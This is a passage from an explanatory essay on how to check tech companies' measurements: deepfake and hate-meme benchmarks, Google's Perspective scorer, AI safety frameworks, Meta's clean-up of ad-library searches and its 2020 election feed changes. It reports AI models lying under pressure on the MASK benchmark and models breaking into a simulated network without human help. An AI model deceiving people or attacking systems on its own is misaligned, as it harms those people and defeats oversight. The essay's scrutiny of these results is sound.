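Later tests on deepfakes that had circulated online found the same weakness. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection from 88 websites in 52 languages, the AUC of freely available video detectors was 50 percent lower than on earlier benchmarks. Poor tuning was part of the problem. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of a simple detector that had done badly on this collection and raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81 percent, about level with the best commercial product. But the gap has not closed, and *Continuously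 Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a set of images that had fooled people, on which the performance of leading detectors fell towards chance.

### The missing sexual deepfakes

Two months before the competition opened, the security firm Deeptrace reported that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it had found online were pornographic (DW, *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise*, 2019). All the pornographic videos showed women, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Deeptrace sold protection against deepfakes, so it stood to gain if the problem looked large, but it had no obvious incentive to make the share of pornography look high.

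Facebook's actors only talked to the camera. Dolhansky and colleagues do not mention sexual deepfakes or describe what the internet clips showed. Some of those clips may have been sexual, but outsiders cannot check because Facebook released only the half of the hidden test that featured the actors.

The omission affects more than the detection score, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate a woman even if every viewer knows it is fake. A competition about videos that mislead viewers therefore misses much of the harm. The designers did consider private victims. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) names harassment as a danger of deepfakes, and the 2020 paper explains that Facebook filmed in everyday settings partly to reflect attacks on people who are not famous.

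The need for consent is a good explanation for the use of actors. Facebook gave this reason in its announcement, before there were any results, and several earlier datasets had used people's faces from YouTube without asking them. Using images without consent is more objectionable when they are sexual, because publishing a collection of them would harm the victims again.

Academic researchers also left these images out. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 13 widely cited deepfake benchmarks and found none that covered intimate images made by the victim's peers, such as classmates. Of 389 papers on detecting a specific kind of deepfake, 276 dealt with face swaps and talking heads, and one dealt with peer-made intimate images. Raza attributes this gap to legal and ethical limits on sharing the images, the habit of copying earlier benchmarks, and the attention that political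 deepfakes attract. The exact counts are uncertain because a keyword program sorted the papers with no systematic check by hand, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if many papers were missorted.

Facebook's interest may still have influenced the choice of problem. Its chief technology officer said in 2020 that deepfakes were "currently not a big issue" for the company but that he wanted to be prepared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*. Facebook already removed nudity, so it could take down a pornographic deepfake without proving it was fake. A misleading video of a politician was harder to handle under the existing rules. This is a self-interested but practical reason to study political deepfakes first, and it involves no wish to hide pornographic ones.

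The evidence therefore supports consent concerns and a shared academic habit as explanations for the gap better than it supports concealment. Neither explains why the paper has no warning about the gap. There were also ways to narrow it. Raza suggests testing on images of consenting adults, or testing inside a platform so that victims' images never leave it. Facebook's competition already ran entrants' software in a sealed system, on clips the entrants could not see.

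### Facebook's hateful memes

A second Facebook test, published in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), measures whether software can understand a meme's picture and caption together. A program that reads only the caption will miss some of the hate. For example, "Love the way you smell today" is pleasant over a picture of roses but insulting over a picture of a skunk.

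The dataset began as more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then kept only memes in English and discarded any with slurs, nudity, calls to violence, self-harm or invitations to terrorism, which left about 46,000. Because nobody knew who owned the original pictures, the annotators rebuilt each meme on a similar photograph licensed from Getty Images, and dropped it if no photograph preserved the meaning. The finished dataset has 10,000 memes.

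These steps probably removed many memes that depend on one famous picture. They also removed some of the most violent material, but in a sample of the finished data, 9.6 percent of the attacks were still violent speech and 2 percent used a slur.

The test set contains:

| Type of meme | Share |
|---|---|
| Hateful only when picture and caption combine | 40% |
| Hateful from the picture or caption alone | 10% |
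| Harmless copy of a hateful meme, with a new picture or caption | 40% |
| Ordinary harmless meme | 10% |

Few people's feeds look like the test data. The data include harmless copies to catch programs that react to single words, and the copies worked. The best of Facebook's baseline models was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for trained people and 50 percent for guessing.

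A reader cannot convert the 69 percent into a success rate on Facebook itself, which could be higher or lower. The test leaves out most slurs, which software finds easily, so it may make detection look worse than it is. It also covers only English and a single country, and detection may be much worse in other languages and countries.

Self-interest is a poor explanation for most of these choices, since they made the software look weak. Kiela and colleagues explain their reasons in detail. They used new pictures because of licensing, and they removed slurs because of their research aim, since a program can spot a slur without looking at the picture. They also warn that their sample may not be representative. They give no such reason for using only English and American groups. Cost is a plausible reason, as annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each finished meme.

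The company had the most influence over the definition of hate. According to the paper, the definition resembles Facebook's own rules. It allows attacks on famous people unless the attacks concern a characteristic such as race or religion. An outside firm supplied the annotators, but they spent four hours learning to apply this definition. Their agreement was 68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, so even with training they often disagreed. A program that scored 100 percent would have learned to enforce something close to Facebook's policy and to miss any harm the policy overlooks.

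### Google's toxicity scorer

Perspective is a program that rates how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released it in 2017 to help publishers moderate discussions, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Researchers have also used it to test language models, by having a model write many passages and reporting how toxic Perspective rates them. Google makes language models too, so a Google program has been used to rate both Google's models and its competitors'.

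A scorer of this kind is trained on comments that people have rated, so it learns their mistakes as well as their good judgements. If raters mistake a friendly greeting in African American English for an insult, the scorer will rate similar greetings as toxic. A language model that writes in the dialect then gets a worse score for harmless text, and its developer can improve the score by training the model to avoid the dialect. Kiela and colleagues mention unwanted bias as a known problem in hate speech detection and cite two 2019 studies on racial bias. Such bias is more likely to come from careless or cheap labelling than from self-interest, because it would also worsen the scores of Google's own language models.

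Changes to the scorer cause a different problem. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) points out that Google did not announce every update to Perspective and did not let researchers use earlier versions. Suppose one team found in 2021 that 30 percent of an old model's passages were toxic, and another team found 20 percent for a new model in 2023. The new model may be safer, or the 2023 version of Perspective may be more lenient. Researchers can address this by scoring both sets of passages again on the same day, but only if the first team saved its text.

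Updates make sense for Perspective's original purpose, since a newspaper wants the best current rating of a comment, even if it differs from the rating two years ago. That was reason enough for Google to make them, with or without a hidden motive. But researchers were relying on a commercial service to stay the same.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Google will keep the service running until 31 December 2026 and will not offer direct help with moving to a replacement. It explains that AI has advanced and the team is turning to new challenges. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure, because so much research on language and online behaviour used the scorer. Unless Google releases the underlying models, outsiders will no longer be able to rescore old passages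 or check many published toxicity figures.

### The missing Facebook users

The Social Science One data, which Facebook shared with academics, left out nearly half of the people the researchers expected to study. Such an omission can bias a result in either direction. Suppose 20 percent of the people in the data had clicked on a false news story. If only 4 percent of the missing people had, the true figure would be about 12 percent, and the published figure would exaggerate the problem. If 36 percent of them had, the true figure would be about 28 percent, and the published figure would make Facebook look better than it should.

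A mistake is the best explanation for the missing data, because Facebook had little to gain from a fault that would discredit its own programme once someone found it. Privacy law can be a good reason to withhold people's data, but a company that withholds data for that reason can say so in the documentation, and the academics did not know the data were missing. Cost is no better an explanation, since Facebook already had the records.

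Self-interest may still have affected how long the mistake lasted. A company has strong reasons to check the figures it gives advertisers, whose payments depend on them, and weaker reasons to check a file for academics who may use it to criticise the company. But the academics could have asked for the total number of users in the file and compared it with Facebook's published totals, which would probably have shown that nearly half were missing.

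## Checking who set the pass mark for AI safety tests

A test with complete data still gives only a score, and someone has to decide which score is safe enough. AI developers set their own pass marks for the gravest dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, in documents called safety frameworks.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy for deciding whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release, or needs extra protection first. The details differ between companies, but the usual steps are these:

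1. The company names the dangers it will look for. For example, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down.
2. It picks tests for each danger.
3. It sets the pass mark.
4. It runs the tests, which includes choosing how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use.
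5. It decides what the scores mean and whether to release the model.

The company judges itself at all five steps. Outsiders often help with the tests, but the company chooses whom to invite and makes the final decision. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Freedman and Hadfield object that the organisations building the models are "also deciding what counts as passing". They want licensed outside verifiers.

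That is a reason to check the mark, and four questions help:

- Did the company fix the mark before it knew the result?
- Does it explain how the mark relates to the harm?
- Would any plausible model fail?
- Has the company moved the mark, or changed the test, after a model came close?

### Scores without a pass mark

Readers often cannot begin to answer these questions, because the company publishes scores without a pass mark. In 2025 one critic reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. The critic objected mainly to missing reasoning, not false numbers.

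OpenAI wrote that its o3 model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI still placed o3 below its danger threshold, but did not say what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but seldom explained what they meant or which ones determined its conclusion.

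The way a company runs a test can also keep its score under the mark. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. If each attempt has an independent 15 percent chance of success, eight attempts give a 73 percent chance of at least one success. The right number of attempts depends on the harm. Someone using a model to design a weapon can try repeatedly, so a single attempt understates the danger. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better set-up, the success rate on one group of tests rose from 5 to 100 percent.

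None of this shows that the models were dangerous. The critic accepted that Meta's model was not, and that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety. Anthropic had also conceded that its Claude Opus 4 model might have dangerous biological abilities. One reader replied that companies would never publish more than suits them, but that outsiders can at least repeat many of the tests on public models. This is true, but by then the company has already decided to release the model.

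### xAI's limit on lying

In its framework of 20 August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) stated that it would deploy a system only with "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This was its only numerical limit for loss of control.

MASK is a benchmark of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, such as acting as spokesman for a company that has lost customers' data. The tester then asks about the same fact neutrally, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and states the opposite.

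The limit does poorly on timing because it appeared together with a model that satisfied it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The later report, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), has the same date as the framework. Grok 4's dishonesty rate was 43 percent, which met the limit. xAI may have settled on the limit earlier, but outsiders can't tell.

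The test's link to the harm is also weak. xAI reasons that a tendency to deceive could make loss of control more likely. That is plausible, but xAI doesn't explain why lying on 49 percent of the questions would be acceptable and 50 percent would not. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* goes further and argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The same framework sets a better justified limit for biology and chemistry: a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI wrote these questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, after working out which steps towards a weapon to block. But if a model answered a random 5 percent of such questions, someone who asked 20 of them would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Whether that is tolerable depends on how much one answer helps, which xAI does not discuss.

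The MASK limit was lenient, but a real model could fail it. Among the first models tested, xAI's own Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of the questions and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5 percent, gentic.news reports.

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, above the framework's limit. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models, though they may have few occasions to lie about a data leak. Coding models also often act with little supervision, which is where loss of control would matter most.

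The scores since then are hard to compare, because xAI changed the test:

| Model | Date | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% (46% without extended reasoning) |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | MASK, modified by xAI | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | "MASK-Rectified" | 0.67% |
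| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | "MASK-Rectified" | 1.9% |

Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point, going by the figures in The Decoder. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about

2 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 3 percentage points

so another 1,000 questions of the same kind could easily have put the model over the limit.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says the next model was tested on a "modified version" of MASK but doesn't describe the modification. The card compares Grok 4.20's score of 27 percent with 43 percent for Grok 4, which is also what Grok 4 scored on the original test. Either Grok 4 happened to score the same on both versions or xAI compared results from two different tests. The comparison also omits Grok 4.1, the model that had nearly failed. The card gives no MASK score for the mode in which several copies of Grok 4.20 work together, because the test interferes with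 the copies' instructions.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) does explain its change. The new grading does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a defensible correction, since an actor is not a liar, and many of the situations in a test like MASK invite role-play. But the change could account for most of the fall from 27 percent to under 1 percent. xAI could settle the question by regrading Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 under the new rule.

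By then the limit no longer decided whether a model could be released. The Grok 4.5 card describes the dishonesty rate as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". A good judge of evidence would make better decisions with this rule than with a single crude number, but the rule is worse for outsiders because no published score could now show that xAI had broken it.

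Whether MASK's makers had ties to xAI is a separate question from how xAI used the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where most of the *Safetywashing* team worked, developed MASK with the data company Scale AI and released it in March 2025. Scale AI has a documented tie to xAI, which thanks it as an evaluation partner in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. But that was a year after xAI adopted the benchmark, so it is weak evidence of influence on the design. Grok 2 also did worse than its main rivals in the early results, which counts against favouritism. Anyone relying on MASK should still check whether people at either organisation were advising xAI in 2025.

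### Promises to pause

A pass mark matters only if failing it has consequences. Several companies had promised to pause development if a model became dangerous before they had adequate safeguards. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. But the changes are in the companies' own documents, so the finding does not depend on the reviewers' opinions.

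Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026 it dropped its core commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave as another reason that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

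Karnofsky is defending his employer's decision, but the argument is sound. If failing a test would stop a company's main product while its competitors carry on, everyone who runs or interprets the test has a reason to conclude that the product passed. A milder penalty makes an honest result more likely but less useful, because the company can admit the danger and still release the model.

Companies can also keep a pass mark unchanged but dispute what they must do when a model reaches it. Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies, describes a case at OpenAI. In February 2026 the company rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for cyber risk, the first model to get that rating. Under OpenAI's framework, the rating appeared to require safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the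 rule only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators found the wording clear.

The dispute with Google was over which model it had tested. Google released an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new safety tests after a material increase in performance. It first answered that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run more tests. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that users had been using the new model all along, which fits the timing, but Google has not confirmed it.

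### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI chose the harder answer in its next important cyber rating. In August 2026, while still developing the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level above "High". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

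OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before this model existed. The mark is a description, not a score, so the company still had to use judgement. But by acting on "cannot rule out", it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training, and promised to let government agencies test it. It later rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical.

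The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, then checked the rating using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, failed every time. The institute concluded that the results supported the Critical rating.

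GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure may be the most useful part of the result, because it means the institute's test divided the models at the same point as OpenAI's ratings. That would be unlikely if OpenAI had chosen its threshold arbitrarily.

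In this test, the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. The results therefore do not show what a customer could do with the public version. Switching off the safeguards was still right for checking this rating, because the rating concerns what the model can do. The missing defenders and the error are more serious limits, because they made the target easier than the "well-protected" one in OpenAI's definition.

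A second outside test, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gave less clear-cut results. It used challenges on real software and hardware, which are closer to the first way of qualifying as Critical. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, against 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI's definition requires either the ability to break into many of the best-protected real systems or the ability to attack a protected network from start to finish, and the evidence that Astra can do the first is weaker than the evidence that it can do the second, which is good.

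OpenAI also had mixed interests in the result. A Critical rating brought delay and expense, but it advertised a very capable model and did not prevent the release. This may be why the company could be candid, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. The case shows that a company can apply its own pass mark strictly, at least when it can still release the model after failing.

### What California and New York require

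Two American state laws require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Both laws leave the pass mark to the company. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. But it does not specify which test score indicates such a risk. When xAI (2025) revised its framework in December to comply with the law, it quoted this definition and kept its own limit of one lie in two.

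In California, a company that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to publish vague frameworks that are hard to break. Gallagher thinks Anthropic responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy the law and left its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. She also points out that the laws don't stop a company from weakening a pass mark that has become inconvenient.

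The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. He is probably right about that, and a pass mark fixed by law in 2025 would already be out of date. But a law could let a company set its own pass mark and still require it to publish the mark before testing, give reasons for it, and report old models' scores again whenever it changes the test. Illinois has gone further on checking by requiring independent audits, but an auditor who can only check whether a company followed its own framework would have to pass a company that followed a weak one.

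## Checking whether the product behaved normally during the test

A strict pass mark gives little protection if the product behaves better during the test than in ordinary use. If the company changes the product while someone is measuring it, the result describes only the changed product, even if the metric is well chosen and the calculations are correct.

Cigarette makers used filter vents to build a difference between testing and normal use into the product. Software companies can create such a difference temporarily. A platform can change what millions of people see for a few weeks and then change it back, and outsiders may have no way to tell. It can also clean up only the part of the product that testers look at, or give testers a different version.

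Platforms and AI developers change their products all the time, so a change during a test is not suspicious in itself. A change matters if it affected the tested part more than the rest of the product, or if it was temporary.

### Signs to look for and records to ask for

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company knew when, where or how testers would look | Testers needed its help | Letters and emails with the testers, and any list of their search terms or questions |
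| Harm fell where testers look, but not by other measures | The other measures are slower to change | The number of items removed, sorted by how staff found them |
| The product changed during the measurement | An emergency, such as a disputed election | A dated log of changes, with the users each one affected |
| The improvement ended soon after the measurement | The emergency passed | The same measurement for the months before and after |
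| The tested version has an unusual name or a footnote | The company was trying out a new version | The exact version tested and the exact version on sale |

Most of these records belong to the company, which may refuse to share them. But outsiders can still check the product without the company's help by repeating the measurement in a way that nobody could predict. A regulator can search for new words, and a buyer can test an AI model through an ordinary customer account. If the repeat measurement shows far more harm than the original, the company should explain the difference.

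### Scam advertisements in Japan

In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset by a flood of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including investment frauds and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. In December 2025 Reuters used internal documents to describe Meta's response, in a report that Carrier Management republished. Meta's staff had estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is up to $7.9 billion a year.

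The regulators were using Meta's own Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms by keyword. Meta had launched it in 2018 as a transparency tool. Its staff noticed that the regulators treated these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. According to the documents, the staff then took these steps:

1. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library.
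2. They ran the same searches themselves, over and over.
3. They deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms.
4. They counted what the searches still found. By the end of the effort it was fewer than 100 ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

Staff said they were managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, meaning how common scams looked to someone searching the library. They wanted to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not require verification. The government may have had other reasons for that decision, and the ministry responsible declined to comment.

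Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built long keyword lists for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta also changed its ad library. Searches began to show only active ads by default, which hid the ones Meta had already blocked. A regulator who wants to know how many scams ran last month needs to see those blocked ads, though the default suits someone who only wants to know what is running today. Meta's systems also began to recheck every ad that came up in a new search, so searching for scams triggered a second inspection of the ads the search returned. Managers considered removing keyword search but decided against it because they were wary of how regulators would react.

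### Why a real reduction can spoil a sample

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "disingenuous" to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading. He said the company also removed the ads from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. This is true, and each deletion protected people in Japan, but it doesn't show how large the overall reduction was.

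Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running, and the regulators' searches would find 1,000 of them. Staff delete 950 of those and nothing else. The regulators see a fall of 95 percent, while the true fall is 9.5 percent. As long as staff delete only what the searches find,

true fall = share of scam ads the searches reach × fall the searches show

Searches give a fair sample of ads only if the ads they find are no more likely to be deleted than other ads. Once staff use the regulators' searches to choose what to delete, the results are weak evidence about the ads those searches miss. Prevalence is harder to distort this way because it is measured from a random sample of views, which staff cannot clean up in advance.

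The documents Reuters describes do not show what share of Japan's scam ads the searches reached. Stone offered some broader evidence, a 50 percent fall in users' reports of scams over the past year. Cleaning up search results alone probably would not have had such a large effect, so Meta's other work against scams may well have helped. But the figure comes from Meta, and reports can also fall because users give up on reporting.

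Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the tactic "regulatory theater". He left the company in 2023, before the Japanese clean-up, so this is his interpretation of the evidence. The documents are stronger evidence because staff state in them why the company changed its product, which outsiders usually have to guess.

The same documents suggest that a local measurement can also mislead by missing harm that moves to other countries. Taiwan forced platforms to verify all advertisers, and in Meta's tests in markets with such rules, scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29 percent. But many scammers advertise in several countries, and Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to people elsewhere. One document said the revenue had moved to the other countries and added, "This would go for harm as well."

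If people in Taiwan saw 1,000 fewer scam ads and people elsewhere saw 800 more, a Taiwanese survey would correctly show a fall of 1,000, although the worldwide total fell by only 200. Nothing in the report suggests that Meta rerouted the ads to improve a measurement. A regulator could still detect this shift by asking for figures from neighbouring markets.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta's changes during the 2020 US presidential election are harder to judge because they had a good public purpose. They overlapped with experiments Meta was running with academics on how its platforms affected voters.

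In the best-known experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to two groups (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). One group kept the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm, while the other saw the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Thorp and Vinson (2024) note in *Context matters in social media* that their political attitudes did not change substantially. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the research showed that the company's algorithms had "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs".

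Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, the observer who called the project "independence by permission", followed it for three years and sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not want other projects to copy the arrangement. He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics took no money from Meta and made the final decisions on methods and interpretation. But Meta paid for the research, kept the raw data on its own systems, could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and did not let the academics invent new features to test.

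In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger counted the word "independent" 18 times in Meta's press release, although he agreed with Wagner that the work was good.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He saw one incident that fitted this description. Meta had refused to give one team data on who follows whom, but after *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used such data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Either way, outsiders working under such an arrangement should ask directly, and in writing, which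 changes the company made to the product during the study.

### The emergency changes to the feed

Around the start of November 2020, Meta began making 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These altered the usual feed partway through the feed study, which compared it with a chronological feed. The published paper did not mention the changes.

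Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for the effect in a separate dataset that Meta had shared with academics. They counted views of links to more than a thousand news sources and used outside ratings to identify the untrustworthy ones. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 percent lower than in the rest of the year they studied. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the feed study's finding that the usual feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

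A rough sum shows how large that part could be. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the usual feed had about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the number by 24 percent for the whole experiment, an unaltered feed would have had

59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78

or 22 percent fewer than the chronological feed. But 3 November came after 40 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes affected only the remaining 51 days, the unaltered feed would have had about 68 items, or 32 percent fewer.

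On these figures, Facebook's ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, though by a smaller margin than the study reported. The emergency changes could explain the whole difference only if they had cut untrustworthy content by about 73 percent over those 51 days. Graham (2024) therefore goes too far in writing, in *Is big tech harming society?*, that the reported reduction was likely due to the changes.

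The sum is only a rough guide because it combines two different measures. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to unreliable news sites, while the feed study counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. Election falsehoods may have surged in November, which would have hidden part of the changes' effect. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes is also not public.

It is less obvious how the emergency changes affected the study's main result, that attitudes did not change. The changes probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups, and their attitudes still did not differ. This makes it a little less likely that such content changes people's minds within three months. But the study was supposed to test Facebook's normal algorithm, and for more than half of the time it tested a milder one, so Clegg's claim about the company's algorithms in general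 does not follow from the result.

### The replies, and the question of motive

The academics replied that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but they stood by their findings. Graham reports that Meta said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. If so, the academics share responsibility for leaving them out of the paper. Either way, readers and reviewers had no warning. The editors of *Science* later published an editorial so that people who came to the paper "would know of these concerns", according to the editor in chief, quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

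Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes, which they call "secret", to putting air filters on factories only while someone measures their pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the measurement well, but there is little evidence for the motive it implies. Meta had an urgent reason to act after the election, and it kept the changes until March 2021, more than two months after the experiment ended. A company that wanted only to influence the study could have stopped in December. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, the senior member of Bagchi's team, even said that he and his colleagues "applaud" Facebook for making the changes, according to UCD, the Dublin university where he works.

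The usual scientific safeguards can do little about changes like these. The academics had registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards, but nothing obliged Meta to register changes to the feed. They had also agreed with Meta that they would publish whatever they found, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks*. That agreement did not stop Meta from changing the conditions of the experiment.

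Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose every major change to their algorithms. They could check the 2020 study only because Meta had shared a second dataset, and by September 2024 Meta had not updated that dataset for two years.

### A later study with the same problem

The emergency changes also affected an experiment from the same project, published in July 2026. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) filtered some users' feeds to remove posts by sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. This cut the users' exposure to these sources by about 70 percent but had no measurable effect on their beliefs or attitudes.

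UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that the comparison group's feed was also cleaner than usual. But this probably made little difference to the result. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. If the emergency changes had already cut such posts by 24 percent, the experiment would have removed about four a day from a normal feed (3 / 0.76 ≈ 3.9). Removing four posts a day for three months would probably not change many more minds than removing three.

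The small number of posts and the short period are therefore more serious limits on this study than the emergency changes.

Some researchers have run such experiments without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a tool that reorders people's feeds on X as they use it, and tested it on 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. An AI model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. Changing where these posts appeared in the feed affected how people felt about their political opponents. X could still have changed the feed that the tool was reordering, but it had no control over the experiment.

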